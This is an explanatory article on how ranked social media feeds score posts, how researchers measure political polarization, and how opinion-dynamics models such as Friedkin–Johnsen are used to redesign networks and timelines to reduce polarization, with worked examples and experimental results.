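# Feed Ranking and Political Polarization: How Timelines Can Be Redesigned and What the Experiments Show

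## How ranked feeds work and what polarization means

A ranked feed, or timeline, is a list of posts that a social media platform's algorithm selects and orders for one user. The older alternative, a chronological feed, shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Instagram and Twitter (now X) switched to ranking in 2016, and Reddit changed its method in 2021, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024). Most large platforms now order posts mainly by predicted engagement, meaning the chance that the user will click, reply, share or keep watching.

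Political polarization is loosely defined as the division of a society into opposed political camps. In the United States, hostility between Democrats and Republicans has grown for about four decades. Feeds determine which political posts many people see, so researchers have asked whether engagement-based ranking has added to this hostility and whether a different ranking could reduce it. Both questions are hard to answer without knowing what a feed algorithm computes and which kind of polarization each study measured.

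### How a platform builds a feed

X has published much of its code, which makes its feed the easiest to follow from start to finish. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces the version of the code that the company released in September 2025. When a user opens the "For You" tab, the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and the system finds the rest among accounts the user doesn't follow, using models of users' interests and past interactions. Filters then remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen and posts older than 48 hours.

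Next comes prediction. For each remaining candidate, a machine-learning model estimates the probability of 15 different reactions, such as a like, a reply or a repost. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the products:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅

The system then adjusts the scores. By default, it multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user does not follow the account, and by 0.75 if the post is a reply, so a reply from an account the user does not follow keeps 0.5625 of its original score. The system sorts the posts by their final scores, filters them again, and inserts advertisements and account suggestions.

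The predictions are based mostly on past behavior. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains that the models use how similar users reacted to similar posts. The predictions are not very accurate for any one person, since users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them. Over millions of users, though, they are accurate enough to identify which posts will spread.

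Other feeds also score posts with a weighted sum of engagement predictions. X (2026) describes this formula in the notes to a rewritten version of its system, with negative weights for the chance that the user will block, mute or report the author. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), who help run the Instagram feed at Meta, describe a similar sum in *Baseline and Incremental*, though the live version also multiplies some groups of terms together. An automated search tunes Instagram's weights in live tests against a few company-wide metrics.

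The weights matter a great deal, but outsiders rarely know them. In X's 2025 code, all 30 weights are set to zero because the company keeps the real values elsewhere. Twitter published its weights in 2023, when a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. In a second essay for the Knight institute, *Twitter showed us its algorithm* (2023), Narayanan called the release the first of its kind by a major platform.

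In 2018, Facebook introduced a ranking formula that counted a reshare 30 times as much as a like. In 2020, the company cut that weight to 1.5. The example below applies both weights to a model's predictions for one user. The probabilities are invented, and a like counts as 1.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reshare | Score with reshare weight 30 | Score with reshare weight 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
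| A cousin's wedding photo | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35 | 0.20 + 0.0075 = 0.2075 |
| An angry post about a politician | 0.08 | 0.020 | 0.08 + 0.60 = 0.68 | 0.08 + 0.03 = 0.11 |

At the old reshare weight, the angry post ranks first, with a score almost twice that of the wedding photo. The two posts tie at 0.24 when the weight is 8, and at the new weight the wedding photo ranks first. The posts and the user's tastes are the same in both columns.

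Facebook made this cut after finding that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. But the weight on comments stayed high, and Narayanan suspects that divisive posts, which reliably draw comments, did even better afterwards. The leaked documents that revealed the weights do not show whether they did.

No term in the sum refers to politics. X's 2025 code can label each post's political inclination, for example as left, right or neutral, but Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, correction or model input in the release that uses the label. If a feed of this type favors partisan anger, the most plausible reason is that people reply to posts that annoy them, and a large weight on replies ranks those posts higher. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) describe engagement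 as at best an indirect proxy for the values users say they hold.

A platform can change its feed by changing the pool of candidates, altering a weight or adding a term to the sum, none of which is hard to build. On Instagram, adding a term is a configuration change that Chen and colleagues say ships in hours and can be removed just as quickly, although it also disturbs the balance among all the other weights.

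Researchers outside the company have to use reranking, which means changing the order or mix of posts after the platform's own algorithm has chosen them. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension that intercepted the top 30 to 50 items Facebook, Reddit or X was about to display. The extension sent them to the researchers' server, which reordered them and in some versions added or removed posts. This method doesn't need the platform's permission, but it reaches only desktop browsers, while most people use social media on their phones.

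### What researchers mean by polarization

At least four different outcomes go by this name, and readers easily take evidence about one of them for evidence about another.

Issue polarization concerns policy questions such as taxes, abortion and immigration. Researchers survey people on each issue, then measure either how widely the answers spread or how far apart the average Democrat and the average Republican are. The two measures can give different results. If every Democrat who opposes abortion and every Republican who supports it switched parties, the gap between the parties would widen, but the spread of answers would stay the same because nobody had changed their mind about abortion. Political scientists call this partisan sorting. *The evolving study of political polarization* (Erdogan, Jaworsky and colleagues, 2026) describes a long dispute over whether American voters have become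 more extreme or only better sorted, in which both sides use the same survey data.

How divided a group is overall differs from how much its members disagree with the people they hear from. Suppose a group has three people on the left and three on the right, with ties only inside each camp. The group is evenly split, yet no two connected people disagree. Adding ties between the camps immediately increases disagreement between connected people, before anyone has changed their opinion. Mathematical models of influence therefore use separate indices for the two quantities.

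The closest measure to the disagreement score in field studies is a tally of the sources of the posts a user sees. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports this tally for all active adult Facebook users in the United States. A Facebook classifier placed each user on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right), and each page or group was placed at the average of its audience. The median user received 50.4% of their content from like-minded sources and 14.7% from sources on the other side, with the remainder from the middle. This is a rough measure of exposure because it classifies posts by their source, so a conservative uncle's fishing photos count as content from the other side for his liberal niece.

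Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other. The standard measure is the feeling thermometer, a survey scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 20 has a gap of 55. Surveys often add questions about social distance, such as whether the respondent would be comfortable having a friend from the other party. Citizens often dislike opposing politicians more than opposing voters, so a question about a party's leaders is likely to draw colder answers than one about its supporters.

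Much of the experimental work on feeds aims at affective polarization, partly because it may lead to democratic backsliding. *Towards global equity in political polarization research* (2025) reports survey evidence from 53 countries that high affective polarization is correlated with democratic backsliding, while high ideological polarization is not. This evidence doesn't establish causation, and no estimate exists for many countries in Africa and Asia. Scholars also disagree about whether affective polarization comes mainly from policy differences or from party membership as a social identity.

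Partisans also hold mistaken beliefs about how hostile the other side is. To measure these beliefs, researchers ask Democrats, for example, how a typical Republican would rate Democrats on the thermometer, then compare the guesses with Republicans' actual ratings. Lees, Cikara and Druckman (2024) analyzed such answers from before and after the 2020 US election in *Why partisans feel hated*. Actual ratings were low before the vote, when Democrats gave Republicans 18.9 on average and Republicans gave Democrats 17.8. Even so, 59% of respondents guessed too low. After the vote, the actual ratings rose by about three points while the guesses fell, and the share who guessed too low rose to 67%.

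These errors may themselves be harmful. *Political polarization and mental wellbeing* (2026) links overestimating the distance between groups to stronger resentment, even where the real divisions are moderate.

So within a few months of 2020, affective polarization and beliefs about it moved in opposite directions. Changing a feed can also affect some political attitudes and not others. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) switched users between X's algorithmic and chronological feeds and found strong effects on opinions about current policy issues but none on which party people said they supported. In its summary of the study, the University of St.Gallen suggests that opinions on current issues change more easily than political identities, which may take much longer to shift than an experiment of several weeks. That seems reasonable, because a user may have voted for the same party for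 twenty years but first heard about a new issue last month, mostly through the feed.

Stray and colleagues' reranked feeds produced a different pattern, with a slight fall in affective polarization but no detectable change in empathy for the other side, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence. A reranking that hides the other side's angriest members could correct only a user's beliefs about that side's hostility, leaving their views on taxation unchanged.

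### How to read the experiments

In a randomized field experiment, researchers randomly assign real users to an altered feed or the ordinary one and later compare the groups. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large for chance to explain must come from the feed and not from the kind of people who use it. Stray and colleagues divided 9,386 users among five altered rankings and a control group for six months around the 2024 US presidential election.

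The method changes the feed only for participants, so their friends still see the old feed and politicians still write for the old algorithm. Stray and colleagues expect that a platform-wide change would have larger effects, but they cannot test this with their design.

Surveys use different scales, so researchers often convert effects into standard deviations by dividing the effect by the typical spread of answers. If people's thermometer gaps typically lie about 30 points from the average gap, a change of 3 points is 0.1 standard deviations. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, an index of affective polarization that combined thermometer ratings with comfort about friendships across party lines fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The thermometer gap alone shrank by about 1.5 points. That is a very small effect for any one person, but it equals about two and a half years of growth in the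 gap at the recent American rate of 0.6 points a year, and a platform could make the same feed change for all its users at once. Authors tend to emphasize whichever description better suits their case.

A null result means that a study detected no effect, and the size of the effects it can rule out depends on its precision. In a 2020 Facebook experiment, Nyhan and colleagues reduced the share of like-minded content to 36.2%, compared with 53.7% in the control group, and found no measurable change in eight political attitudes, including affective polarization. With 23,377 users, they could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more in either direction, which is strong evidence that the change had no large effect. But they could not rule out an effect of 0.027, so their null result does not contradict the small positive result from 2024. The two teams also changed different things,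 so their results could differ for that reason too.

### Where the disagreement lies

Researchers disagree about how to change feeds. Some computer scientists model a network in which people's opinions shift toward those they hear, then calculate which mix of voices would lower polarization most without changing any timeline beyond a set limit. Others rank posts by their content, without modeling who influences whom. They raise posts that people on both sides value, or that show curiosity and compassion, and some also rank insults lower. Their approach has shown modest results with real users.

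Skeptics conclude from the same experiments, especially the null results from Facebook, that changing feeds has little effect on polarization. They argue that people form their political loyalties outside the platform, and that reordering posts for a few months does little to change them.

Another objection is that platform operators should not steer what citizens think and feel about politics, even with good intentions. This objection becomes more serious as the effects get larger. Stray and colleagues accept that algorithms meant to shift attitudes raise serious ethical and political questions. Narayanan offers a partial answer, which is that no feed design is neutral. Showing the newest posts first is also an algorithm, and it too gives more reach to accounts that already have it.

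## The case for optimising who influences whom

A platform builds feeds one user at a time, but polarization is a property of a whole population. If Anna's feed shows her more posts from Ben, Anna's posts may change, and so may the views of people who follow her. The same small change can affect polarization a great deal in one part of a network and hardly at all in another. Some computer scientists conclude that a platform should first model who influences whom, then calculate which feed changes would lower polarization most. Nearly all of these researchers use the same model of influence.

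### How opinions settle

The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published their model in 1990. It covers one issue at a time and treats opinions as numbers, for example from −1 (firmly against) to +1 (firmly for). Each person i has an innate opinion sᵢ, which is private and never changes, and an expressed opinion zᵢ, which responds to other people. The weight wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between persons i and j. *Rebalancing Social Feed to Minimize Polarization and Disagreement* (Cinus, Gionis and Bonchi, 2023) interprets this weight as how often one account's posts appear in another user's feed.

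In every round, each person adopts a weighted average of their own innate opinion and the opinions they hear:

new zᵢ = (sᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼzⱼ) / (1 + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ)

The innate opinion always has a weight of 1. Suppose two people have innate opinions of +1 and −1 and a connection of weight 1. In the first round, each averages +1 and −1 and moves to 0. In the second, each averages 0 with their innate opinion, which gives +0.5 and −0.5. The next rounds give ±0.25 and ±0.375, and the values converge to ±1/3. Differences therefore persist in the Friedkin–Johnsen model, unlike in an older model published by Morris DeGroot in 1974, which has no innate opinions and in which everyone in a connected network ends up agreeing.

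Once opinions stop moving, the rule can be rearranged so that each person satisfies

zᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(zᵢ − zⱼ) = sᵢ

The sum in the middle is the total difference between a person and the people they hear, with stronger connections counting for more. A matrix called the Laplacian, written L, computes this sum for everyone at once. Its diagonal holds each person's total connection weight, and its other entries hold the individual weights with a minus sign. The equations for all the people then become (I + L)z = s, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves opinions as they are. The solution is

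z = (I + L)⁻¹s

Each row of (I + L)⁻¹ sums to 1, as Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2025) note in *Efficient Algorithms for Relevant Quantities of Friedkin-Johnsen Opinion Dynamics Model*. Each expressed opinion is therefore a weighted average of innate opinions, including those of strangers several connections away. If influence runs equally in both directions, the average expressed opinion also equals the average innate opinion, so influence can draw people together but cannot move them all to the left or right.

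### Polarization and disagreement as two numbers

The mathematics is simplest if opinions are first shifted so that their average is zero. The polarization index P is then the sum of everyone's squared expressed opinions. The disagreement index D takes each connected pair, squares the difference between their expressed opinions, multiplies it by the weight of the connection, and adds up the results. In matrix form, P = zᵀz and D = zᵀLz. Because (I + L)z = s, the two combine neatly:

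P + D = zᵀ(I + L)z = zᵀs = sᵀ(I + L)⁻¹s

A researcher can therefore calculate the total directly from the innate opinions and the network, without simulating any rounds of conversation.

For the two people with innate opinions of +1 and −1, a connection of weight w gives z = ±1/(1 + 2w), so P = 2/(1 + 2w)², D = 4w/(1 + 2w)² and P + D = 2/(1 + 2w).

| Connection weight w | Expressed opinions | Polarization P | Disagreement D | P + D |
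|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | ±0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | ±0.33 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

At a weight of 0, the two people never hear each other, so their opinions are as far apart as possible but disagreement is 0. A platform that measured only disagreement between connected users might conclude that separating them had worked perfectly. As the weight rises to 0.5, polarization falls by three quarters while disagreement climbs to its peak. Above 0.5, both fall.

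Recommending a new connection involves the same tradeoff. In *Minimizing Polarization and Disagreement in Social Networks*, Musco, Musco and Tsourakakis (2017) consider three people with innate opinions of 0, 0 and 1, and one connection of weight 1 to add. Connecting the two who already agree causes no disagreement but leaves polarization at 0.667. Connecting one of them to the third person creates disagreement of 0.111 but cuts polarization to 0.222, so the sum of the two is half as large.

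For a given set of innate opinions, each unit taken off P + D adds a unit of total stress. Researchers using the Friedkin–Johnsen model define a person's stress as the squared gap between their innate and expressed opinions, plus their weighted squared differences with the people they hear. Wang and colleagues count each connection once when they total this stress, so the total equals the disagreement index plus everyone's squared gap. The tradeoff follows from a conservation law found in earlier work and described in *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks* (Chitra and Musco, 2019), under which polarization, twice the disagreement and the total squared gap have a constant sum. In the model, people become less polarized by saying things they do not quite believe and by hearing more from people they disagree with. For example, connecting the two people in the table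 at weight 1 lowers P + D from 2 to 0.67 and raises their total stress from 0 to 1.33.

### The best possible network

Musco and colleagues asked what network would minimize P + D if a designer could redistribute connection weight freely among all pairs of people while keeping the total the same. They proved that this problem is convex, so a computer can find the best network by repeatedly making small changes that lower P + D, without getting stuck at a worse solution. They also proved that there is always a network with few connections that comes very close to the best one. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, calls such sparse networks optimal, although Musco and colleagues proved only that they are nearly optimal.

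Convexity depends on adding polarization (P) and disagreement (D) with equal weight. Musco and colleagues showed that minimizing disagreement alone is not convex, and they report that other unequal weightings are also not convex. The equal weighting is therefore partly a mathematical convenience. Rácz and Rigobon (2022), in *Towards Consensus*, object that it also distorts the result. Polarization grows with the number of people and disagreement with the number of connections, so in a dense network the total is mostly disagreement.

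Musco and colleagues tested their method on 548 Twitter users who discussed the 2013 Delhi election and 556 Reddit users who posted about politics. Software estimated the users' opinions from their text. On Reddit, two people counted as connected if they had both posted in at least two other forums, which is weak evidence of influence. Optimizing the Twitter network lowered the index from 199.84 to 30.11. The optimized network spread the weight over 120,000 pairs of users, but a thinned version with only 3,455 connections, fewer than in the original network, did almost exactly as well. The best networks did not separate into two camps and looked closer to random.

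The reported fall in P + D on Reddit, from 138.02 to 0.0022, or more than 60,000-fold, cannot be right. If each of the 8,969 original connections has a weight of 1, the formula implies that rearranging them can shrink the index by at most about 18,000-fold. The starting value probably still includes the average opinion, which the definition subtracts. For 556 people with an average near 0.5, this would add about 139. The Twitter starting value is also suspect, since 548 people with opinions between 0 and 1 cannot score above 137. The theorems don't depend on these figures, but the size of the improvement remains uncertain.

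### When a platform minimizes disagreement

Chitra and Musco assumed that a platform tries to keep users engaged, that users engage more with people they agree with, and that the platform therefore adjusts connection weights to reduce disagreement. Opinions settle, the platform changes the weights, and the cycle repeats. Two constraints keep the changes realistic. Each user's total weight stays the same, so nobody spends less time on the platform, and a parameter ε limits how far the weights as a whole can move from their original values.

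On the same Twitter and Reddit networks, small changes at ε = 0.5 increased polarization about 60-fold on Twitter and about 700-fold on Reddit. On Reddit, disagreement also rose unless ε was at least 0.7, even though the platform's goal was to reduce it.

The two-person example helps explain this failure. At a weight of 1, disagreement is 0.44. Halving the weight raises it to 0.5, because with less contact the two people's opinions drift apart to ±0.5. The platform instead calculates a fall to 0.22, because it uses the opinions they express today. In a larger network, it would move the lost weight to like-minded users.

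Chitra and Musco also explain why the increases are so large. They consider two equal camps, one with innate opinions of +1 and the other of −1, where each person has on average c connections to the other camp. In the averaged version of this network, polarization is 1/(1 + 2c)² of its maximum, which matches the two-person formula with c in place of w. Reducing these connections from five per person to one raises polarization about 13-fold, from below 1% of the maximum to 11%. The number of connections inside each camp makes no difference. Chitra and Musco call this a fragile consensus, because people agree only as long as a few ties between the camps remain. Randomly generated networks follow the same pattern up to a constant factor.

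The 700-fold increase is therefore so large partly because the modeled network started close to consensus. The assumption about engagement is also open to doubt. Divisive posts reliably draw comments, so a platform that rewards comments may bring opponents into contact, though not on friendly terms.

As a remedy, Chitra and Musco propose adding a penalty to the platform's goal, equal to a constant times the sum of the squared weights. When the total weight is fixed, this sum is smallest if the weight is spread evenly, so the penalty discourages the platform from concentrating a user's attention on a few like-minded accounts. With the constant at 0.2, polarization rose by at most 4% on either network, however much change they allowed. Disagreement, which the platform wants to reduce, rose by at most 5%. If these figures carried over to a real platform, the company would lose little by preventing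 the harm. But the simulation measures that loss in disagreement, and nobody knows how that converts into time spent or advertising revenue.

### Smaller changes to an existing network

No company will rebuild its social network from scratch, so later work starts from the existing one. In *Minimizing Polarization and Disagreement in Social Networks via Link Recommendation*, Zhu, Bao and Zhang (2021) add a fixed number k of new connections, as a "people you may know" feature might. They proved that adding a connection never raises P + D. For two people u and v, the reduction is

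(zᵤ − zᵥ)² / (1 + rᵤᵥ)

where r lies between 0 and 2 and measures how far apart the two are in the network. For the two people in the table, who start with no connection, this gives 4/3, which is exactly the drop from 2 to 0.67. The best candidates are therefore pairs whose expressed opinions differ widely, with an adjustment for their positions in the network.

Zhu and colleagues add the single best connection, recalculate, and repeat, because checking every possible set of k connections would take far too long. They proved that this method achieves at least a certain fraction of the best possible reduction, although the fraction depends on the network. A faster version approximates the calculation for very large networks.

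Rácz and Rigobon also limit the planner to k pairs but minimize polarization alone. This makes the problem harder, because a new connection can now increase polarization. Consider a network of three people with innate opinions of 0, 0.4 and 1, the values in their own example. If the first and third are connected with weight 1, they express 0.33 and 0.67, the second stays at 0.4, and polarization is 0.062. Connecting the first and second with the same weight moves the first up to 0.35, which in turn raises the third to 0.675. It also pulls the second down to 0.375, further from the group's average of 0.47. Polarization rises to 0.065. The total P + D still falls, as Zhu and colleagues' theorem requires, because disagreement drops by more than polarization rises.

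Rácz and Rigobon tested several rules of thumb for choosing which people to connect. One repeatedly connects the two unconnected people who disagree most. In networks with clearly separated communities, such rules reduced polarization substantially with few new connections. Two of the rules also made people with extreme opinions more central to the network, a side effect a platform might not want even if measured polarization fell.

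A planner may not know people's opinions, or may need one network that works for many issues. For this case, Rácz and Rigobon looked for the network with the lowest polarization under the worst possible set of innate opinions, and proved that it is the one with the largest spectral gap. This gap is a number computed from the network's Laplacian, and it is small when the network nearly splits into separate parts. For two people joined by a connection of weight w, it is 2w. The planner can then strengthen the weakest connections between the network's parts without using anyone's political opinions.

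A recommendation also has to interest the user. In *On the Relationship Between Relevance and Conflict in Online Social Link Recommendations*, Wang and Kleinberg (2023) study whether connections chosen for relevance tend to raise or lower the two indices. They find that some recommendation algorithms reduce them more than others, so relevance and lower polarization are not always opposed.

Cinus and colleagues change only how much weight a user's feed gives to each account the user already follows, without adding connections or changing the user's total weight. Influence runs only from the followed account to the follower, which fits X better than a network of mutual friends does. However, the problem is no longer convex, so their algorithm, which takes small downhill steps and corrects any weights that break the rules, may stop at a solution that is not the best one.

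They ran the method on twelve networks. On a network of 7,281 Twitter users who discussed Brexit, it left P + D 28% lower than without any intervention. Giving more weight to accounts with opposing views lowered P + D by 20%, almost three quarters as much, and favoring neutral accounts lowered it by 19%. Favoring popular accounts raised it slightly. Across the networks, the method's reductions ranged from about 7% to 46%. The largest network, with two million users, took less than an hour and a half to process. In most of the networks the opinions were artificial, so these figures mainly show that the method scales and that it beats simple rules within the model.

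### Other targets

Two recent projects keep the network but change the goal or the type of intervention. In *Quantifying and Minimizing Perception Gap in Social Networks*, Gehlot, Gan and colleagues (2025) aim to correct users' impressions of what others think. For each person, they average the opinions visible in that person's immediate circle, including the person's own, and subtract the average of the whole network. They then square these differences and add them up to get their index. They assume that opinions are fixed and that people do not influence one another.

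If three people hold opinion −1, three hold +1, and each is connected only to their own camp, each person sees an average of −1 or +1. The true average is 0, so the index is 6. Connecting everyone to everyone lowers it to 0. Reducing the index is an attractive goal because it corrects people's mistaken picture of the average opinion and leaves their own views alone. However, the index covers only the average opinion, whereas surveys such as Lees and colleagues' measure false beliefs about the other side's hostility.

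Gehlot and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm for choosing k new connections to minimize this index can guarantee a result within any fixed factor of the best one. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP. But simple methods that add one connection at a time came close to the best solution in their tests on data from real networks, including Reddit, Twitter and Facebook.

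The other project, by Liao, Zhang and Zhou (2026), is a planner called *PACIFIER*. It selects users one at a time and sets either their innate or their expressed opinion to neutral, without changing connection weights. The planner is a neural network trained on artificial two-camp networks of fewer than 50 people. Liao and colleagues then tested it on 15 Twitter networks with up to 155,599 users. They scored each plan by the average share of polarization left after each step, which rewards early reductions. The planner beat the strongest competing method by up to 35.3%. On networks of about 450 users, it came within 3% of a method that recalculates everyone's opinions after every step, and ran about 600 times faster.

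This approach is useful for identifying whose opinions matter most in a divided network, but it is less practical as an intervention because a platform cannot make a chosen user neutral. The planner can also remove users from the network. A platform can do this too, but removing people to lower a polarization score would be far harder to defend than reordering posts.

### The gap between a network and a feed

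All of these methods rely on the model's assumption that hearing someone's opinion always pulls the listener's toward it. Rácz and Rigobon acknowledge that contact with opponents can have no effect on real people or even harden their views. In that case, the recommendation to connect people who disagree could be wrong.

The methods also need opinion data. *Sublinear-Time Opinion Estimation in the Friedkin-Johnsen Model* (Neumann, Dong and Peng, 2024) shows that polarization and disagreement can be estimated from a sample of users, without access to the whole network, which makes a platform easier to monitor. But deciding whose weight to change still requires knowing particular people's political views, except in the version designed for the worst case.

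Even with perfect data, a platform would not know how to carry out the solution. Zhou, Garimella and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling the Impact of Timeline Algorithms on Opinion Dynamics Using Low-rank Updates*, point out that the earlier methods edit the network directly, in ways that don't correspond to anything a timeline algorithm does. The feeds of X and Instagram score individual posts by predicted reactions and have no setting for how much one person influences another. An instruction to give Ben 12% more weight in Anna's feed also doesn't specify which of Ben's posts to show, and most of them may not be about politics. Zhou and colleagues instead adjust the mix of topics in each user's timeline, which a platform can control, and calculate how that changes the network of influence.

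## Optimising the timeline within a budget

A ranked feed divides its space among topics such as politics and sport. Zhou and colleagues calculate how a platform could change these shares, within a set limit, to lower P + D, the sum of the polarization and disagreement indices. They first have to convert each user's mix of topics into influence between people.

### From topics to influence

The model keeps the original network of who follows whom and adds a second network for the timeline, described by two tables. X has a row for each user and a column for each topic, and each entry gives the topic's share of that user's timeline. Y has a row for each topic and a column for each user, and each entry gives the share of the topic's recommended posts that the user wrote. Every row in both tables adds up to 1.

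Suppose Anna's timeline is 60% left-wing politics, 30% sport and 10% right-wing politics, so Anna's row of X is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Ben writes 20% of the right-wing posts that the platform recommends, 5% of the sport posts and none of the left-wing ones. Ben's share of Anna's timeline is then

0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.035

or 3.5%. Multiplying X by Y gives this share for every pair of users at once. The calculation assumes that a topic has the same mix of authors in everyone's timeline, so the platform cannot pick out the friendliest right-wing posts for Anna.

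The product XY describes only the influence of authors on readers. Zhou and colleagues add its transpose, YᵀXᵀ, which is the same table with authors and readers swapped. Anna and Ben then influence each other equally. They justify this by arguing that authors want to write what their audience likes. The formula P + D = sᵀ(I + L)⁻¹s also requires this symmetry. Equal influence is a strong assumption for the platform X, where a senator may have a million followers and read almost none of them.

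The matrix of added connections is

A_X = (CW / 2n)(XY + YᵀXᵀ)

where n is the number of users, W is the total weight of the connections in the original network, and C is a number that the researcher chooses. The entries in the second bracket always add up to 2n, because each user's timeline adds up to 1 and the transpose counts it again. The scaling turns this total into CW. C therefore sets how strongly the timeline influences people compared with the accounts they follow. Zhou and colleagues suggest that 10% or 50% may be realistic, but they do not estimate C from data.

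They describe C as the fraction by which the timeline increases the total connection weight. Taken literally, the formula adds only half that much, because the sum over A_X counts each pair of users twice and W counts each connection once. On their larger network, the average account has about 20 connections, and C = 0.1 adds the equivalent of about one more for each account. If Anna's posts make up 1% of Ben's timeline and Ben's posts never appear in Anna's, the link between them has a weight of about 0.005, compared with 1 for an ordinary connection.

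A timeline contains posts from many authors, so A_X connects far more pairs of people than the original network does. On the larger network it has 732 million entries, about a third of which are not zero. But A_X is low-rank, meaning that it is produced by multiplying much narrower matrices, and with 100 topics, X and Y together contain only about 5.4 million numbers. The Woodbury identity, a standard formula for such matrices, lets the computer solve a series of equations on the original network, which has few connections, and then invert a matrix with 200 rows, two for each topic, instead of one with 27,058. This shortens one round of optimization from 1,530 seconds to less than 8, with a negligible loss of accuracy.

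### What the platform may change

The platform may change only X. The authors shown for each topic, the network of followers and everyone's innate opinions stay fixed. The task is to find the X that minimizes

f(X) = sᵀ(I + L + L_X)⁻¹s

where L_X is the Laplacian of the timeline network, built in the same way as L. This is the same formula for P + D as before, with the timeline's connections included.

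Each row must still add up to 1, because giving a user more of one topic leaves less room for the others. Each entry must also stay between 0 and 1, and within a distance θ, the intervention budget, of its starting value. At θ = 0.1, Anna's timeline has the following limits.

| Topic | Starting share | Lowest allowed | Highest allowed | One allowed timeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing politics | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
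| Sport | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Right-wing politics | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With only three topics, the platform can replace at most 10% of the timeline, or 5 posts in 50. In the last column, Ben's share of Anna's timeline rises from 3.5% to 5.5%.

The budget is much looser for users with many interests, because θ limits the change in each topic rather than the total change. If a user has twenty topics at 5% each, a limit of 0.1 allows the platform to remove any of them completely. Using only those twenty topics, it can raise six to 15% and a seventh to 10%, then drop the other thirteen, which replaces 65% of the timeline. If it can also use new topics, it can replace the entire timeline with ten of them at 10% each without changing any topic's share by more than 0.1.

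Zhou and colleagues' data has 100 topics, so their rules allow this. They do not report how much of the average timeline their algorithm replaced. The formula does not reward keeping a timeline as it was, so the algorithm will use any part of the budget that improves its score. A separate cap on the total change to each user's timeline would fix this.

The limits can also differ by user and topic. A platform could forbid any increase in a topic that a user finds irrelevant, or freeze political topics altogether. Zhou and colleagues intend the limits to keep recommendations relevant and ethically acceptable, but leave the platform to decide which limits would do that.

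### Finding the best timelines

The problem is convex, like the network design problem that Musco and colleagues studied. The index is a convex function of the connection weights, the weights depend linearly on X, and any mixture of two allowed timelines is also allowed. An algorithm that keeps lowering the index will therefore reach the best solution. Zhou and colleagues report only the sum P + D, so their results do not show how much of any improvement comes from lower polarization.

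To know which way is downhill, the algorithm needs the gradient, which gives the rate at which the index changes if user i sees slightly more of topic j. Zhou and colleagues write it as a matrix formula with three terms, but each entry simplifies to

−(CW / 2n) Σᵣ Yⱼᵣ(zᵢ − zᵣ)²

For each author r who posts on the topic, the calculation squares the gap between the user's expressed opinion and the author's. It then averages the squared gaps, giving more weight to authors whose posts appear more often. The index falls faster when this average is larger.

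Suppose Anna's expressed opinion is −0.5, where negative numbers mean left. Left-wing authors are also at −0.5, sport authors are at 0 and right-wing authors are at +0.5. The average squared gaps are 0 for left-wing politics, 0.25 for sport and 1 for right-wing politics. Replacing left-wing posts with right-wing ones would therefore lower the index most. At θ = 0.1, this gives the timeline in the last column of the table, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

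Zhou and colleagues call their algorithm GDPM, for gradient descent-based polarization minimization. In each round, it computes everyone's expressed opinions under the current timelines, calculates the gradient and changes every timeline in the direction that lowers the index. The new timelines usually break the rules, so the algorithm then replaces each one with the closest allowed timeline, a step called projection.

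For Anna, a first step might produce (0.6, 0.35, 0.3). These shares add up to 1.25, and the last is over its limit of 0.2. The closest allowed timeline is (0.525, 0.275, 0.2). If opinions barely change in the meantime, a second step of the same size, followed by projection, gives (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and further steps don't change it. GDPM also uses information from earlier rounds, a standard way to reduce the number of rounds needed.

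Zhou and colleagues prove that GDPM can get as close to the best solution as desired. With few topics and a sparse network, the time needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of connections times the square root of the number of users. By this estimate, a network with four times as many users and connections would take about eight times as long. The proof requires steps so small that the algorithm would be slow, but in practice the researchers used larger steps and reached the same result.

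GDPM took about 19 minutes to run 150 rounds on the network of 27,058 accounts using an ordinary workstation, and about 100 rounds were enough. A general-purpose solver ran out of memory on networks of more than 500 users, even with 102 gigabytes available. GDPM also ran on a YouTube network with 1.1 million users, so computing time is unlikely to stop a platform from trying it. Later work has sped up calculations of this kind, though *Fast Computation and Optimization for Opinion-Based Quantities of Friedkin-Johnsen Model* (2026) applies its faster method to adding connections, not to changing timelines.

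### Data and results

Outsiders cannot see how a platform composes its timelines, so Zhou and colleagues used people's posts and retweets as a stand-in. They started from an older list of accounts that were active in American political discussions. In March 2022, they began collecting the followers and up to 3,200 recent posts of each account in a random sample from this list. Only 30% to 50% of the accounts were still active and public. The resulting networks are X-Small, with 1,011 accounts and 1,960 connections, and X-Large, with 27,058 accounts and 268,860 connections.

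The researchers estimated each account's innate opinion from the political accounts it followed, then rescaled the scores to run from −1 to 1. Most accounts were clearly on one side or the other. Software grouped the hashtags into 100 topics. An account's hashtags determined its row of X, and its share of the retweets on each topic determined its entries in Y.

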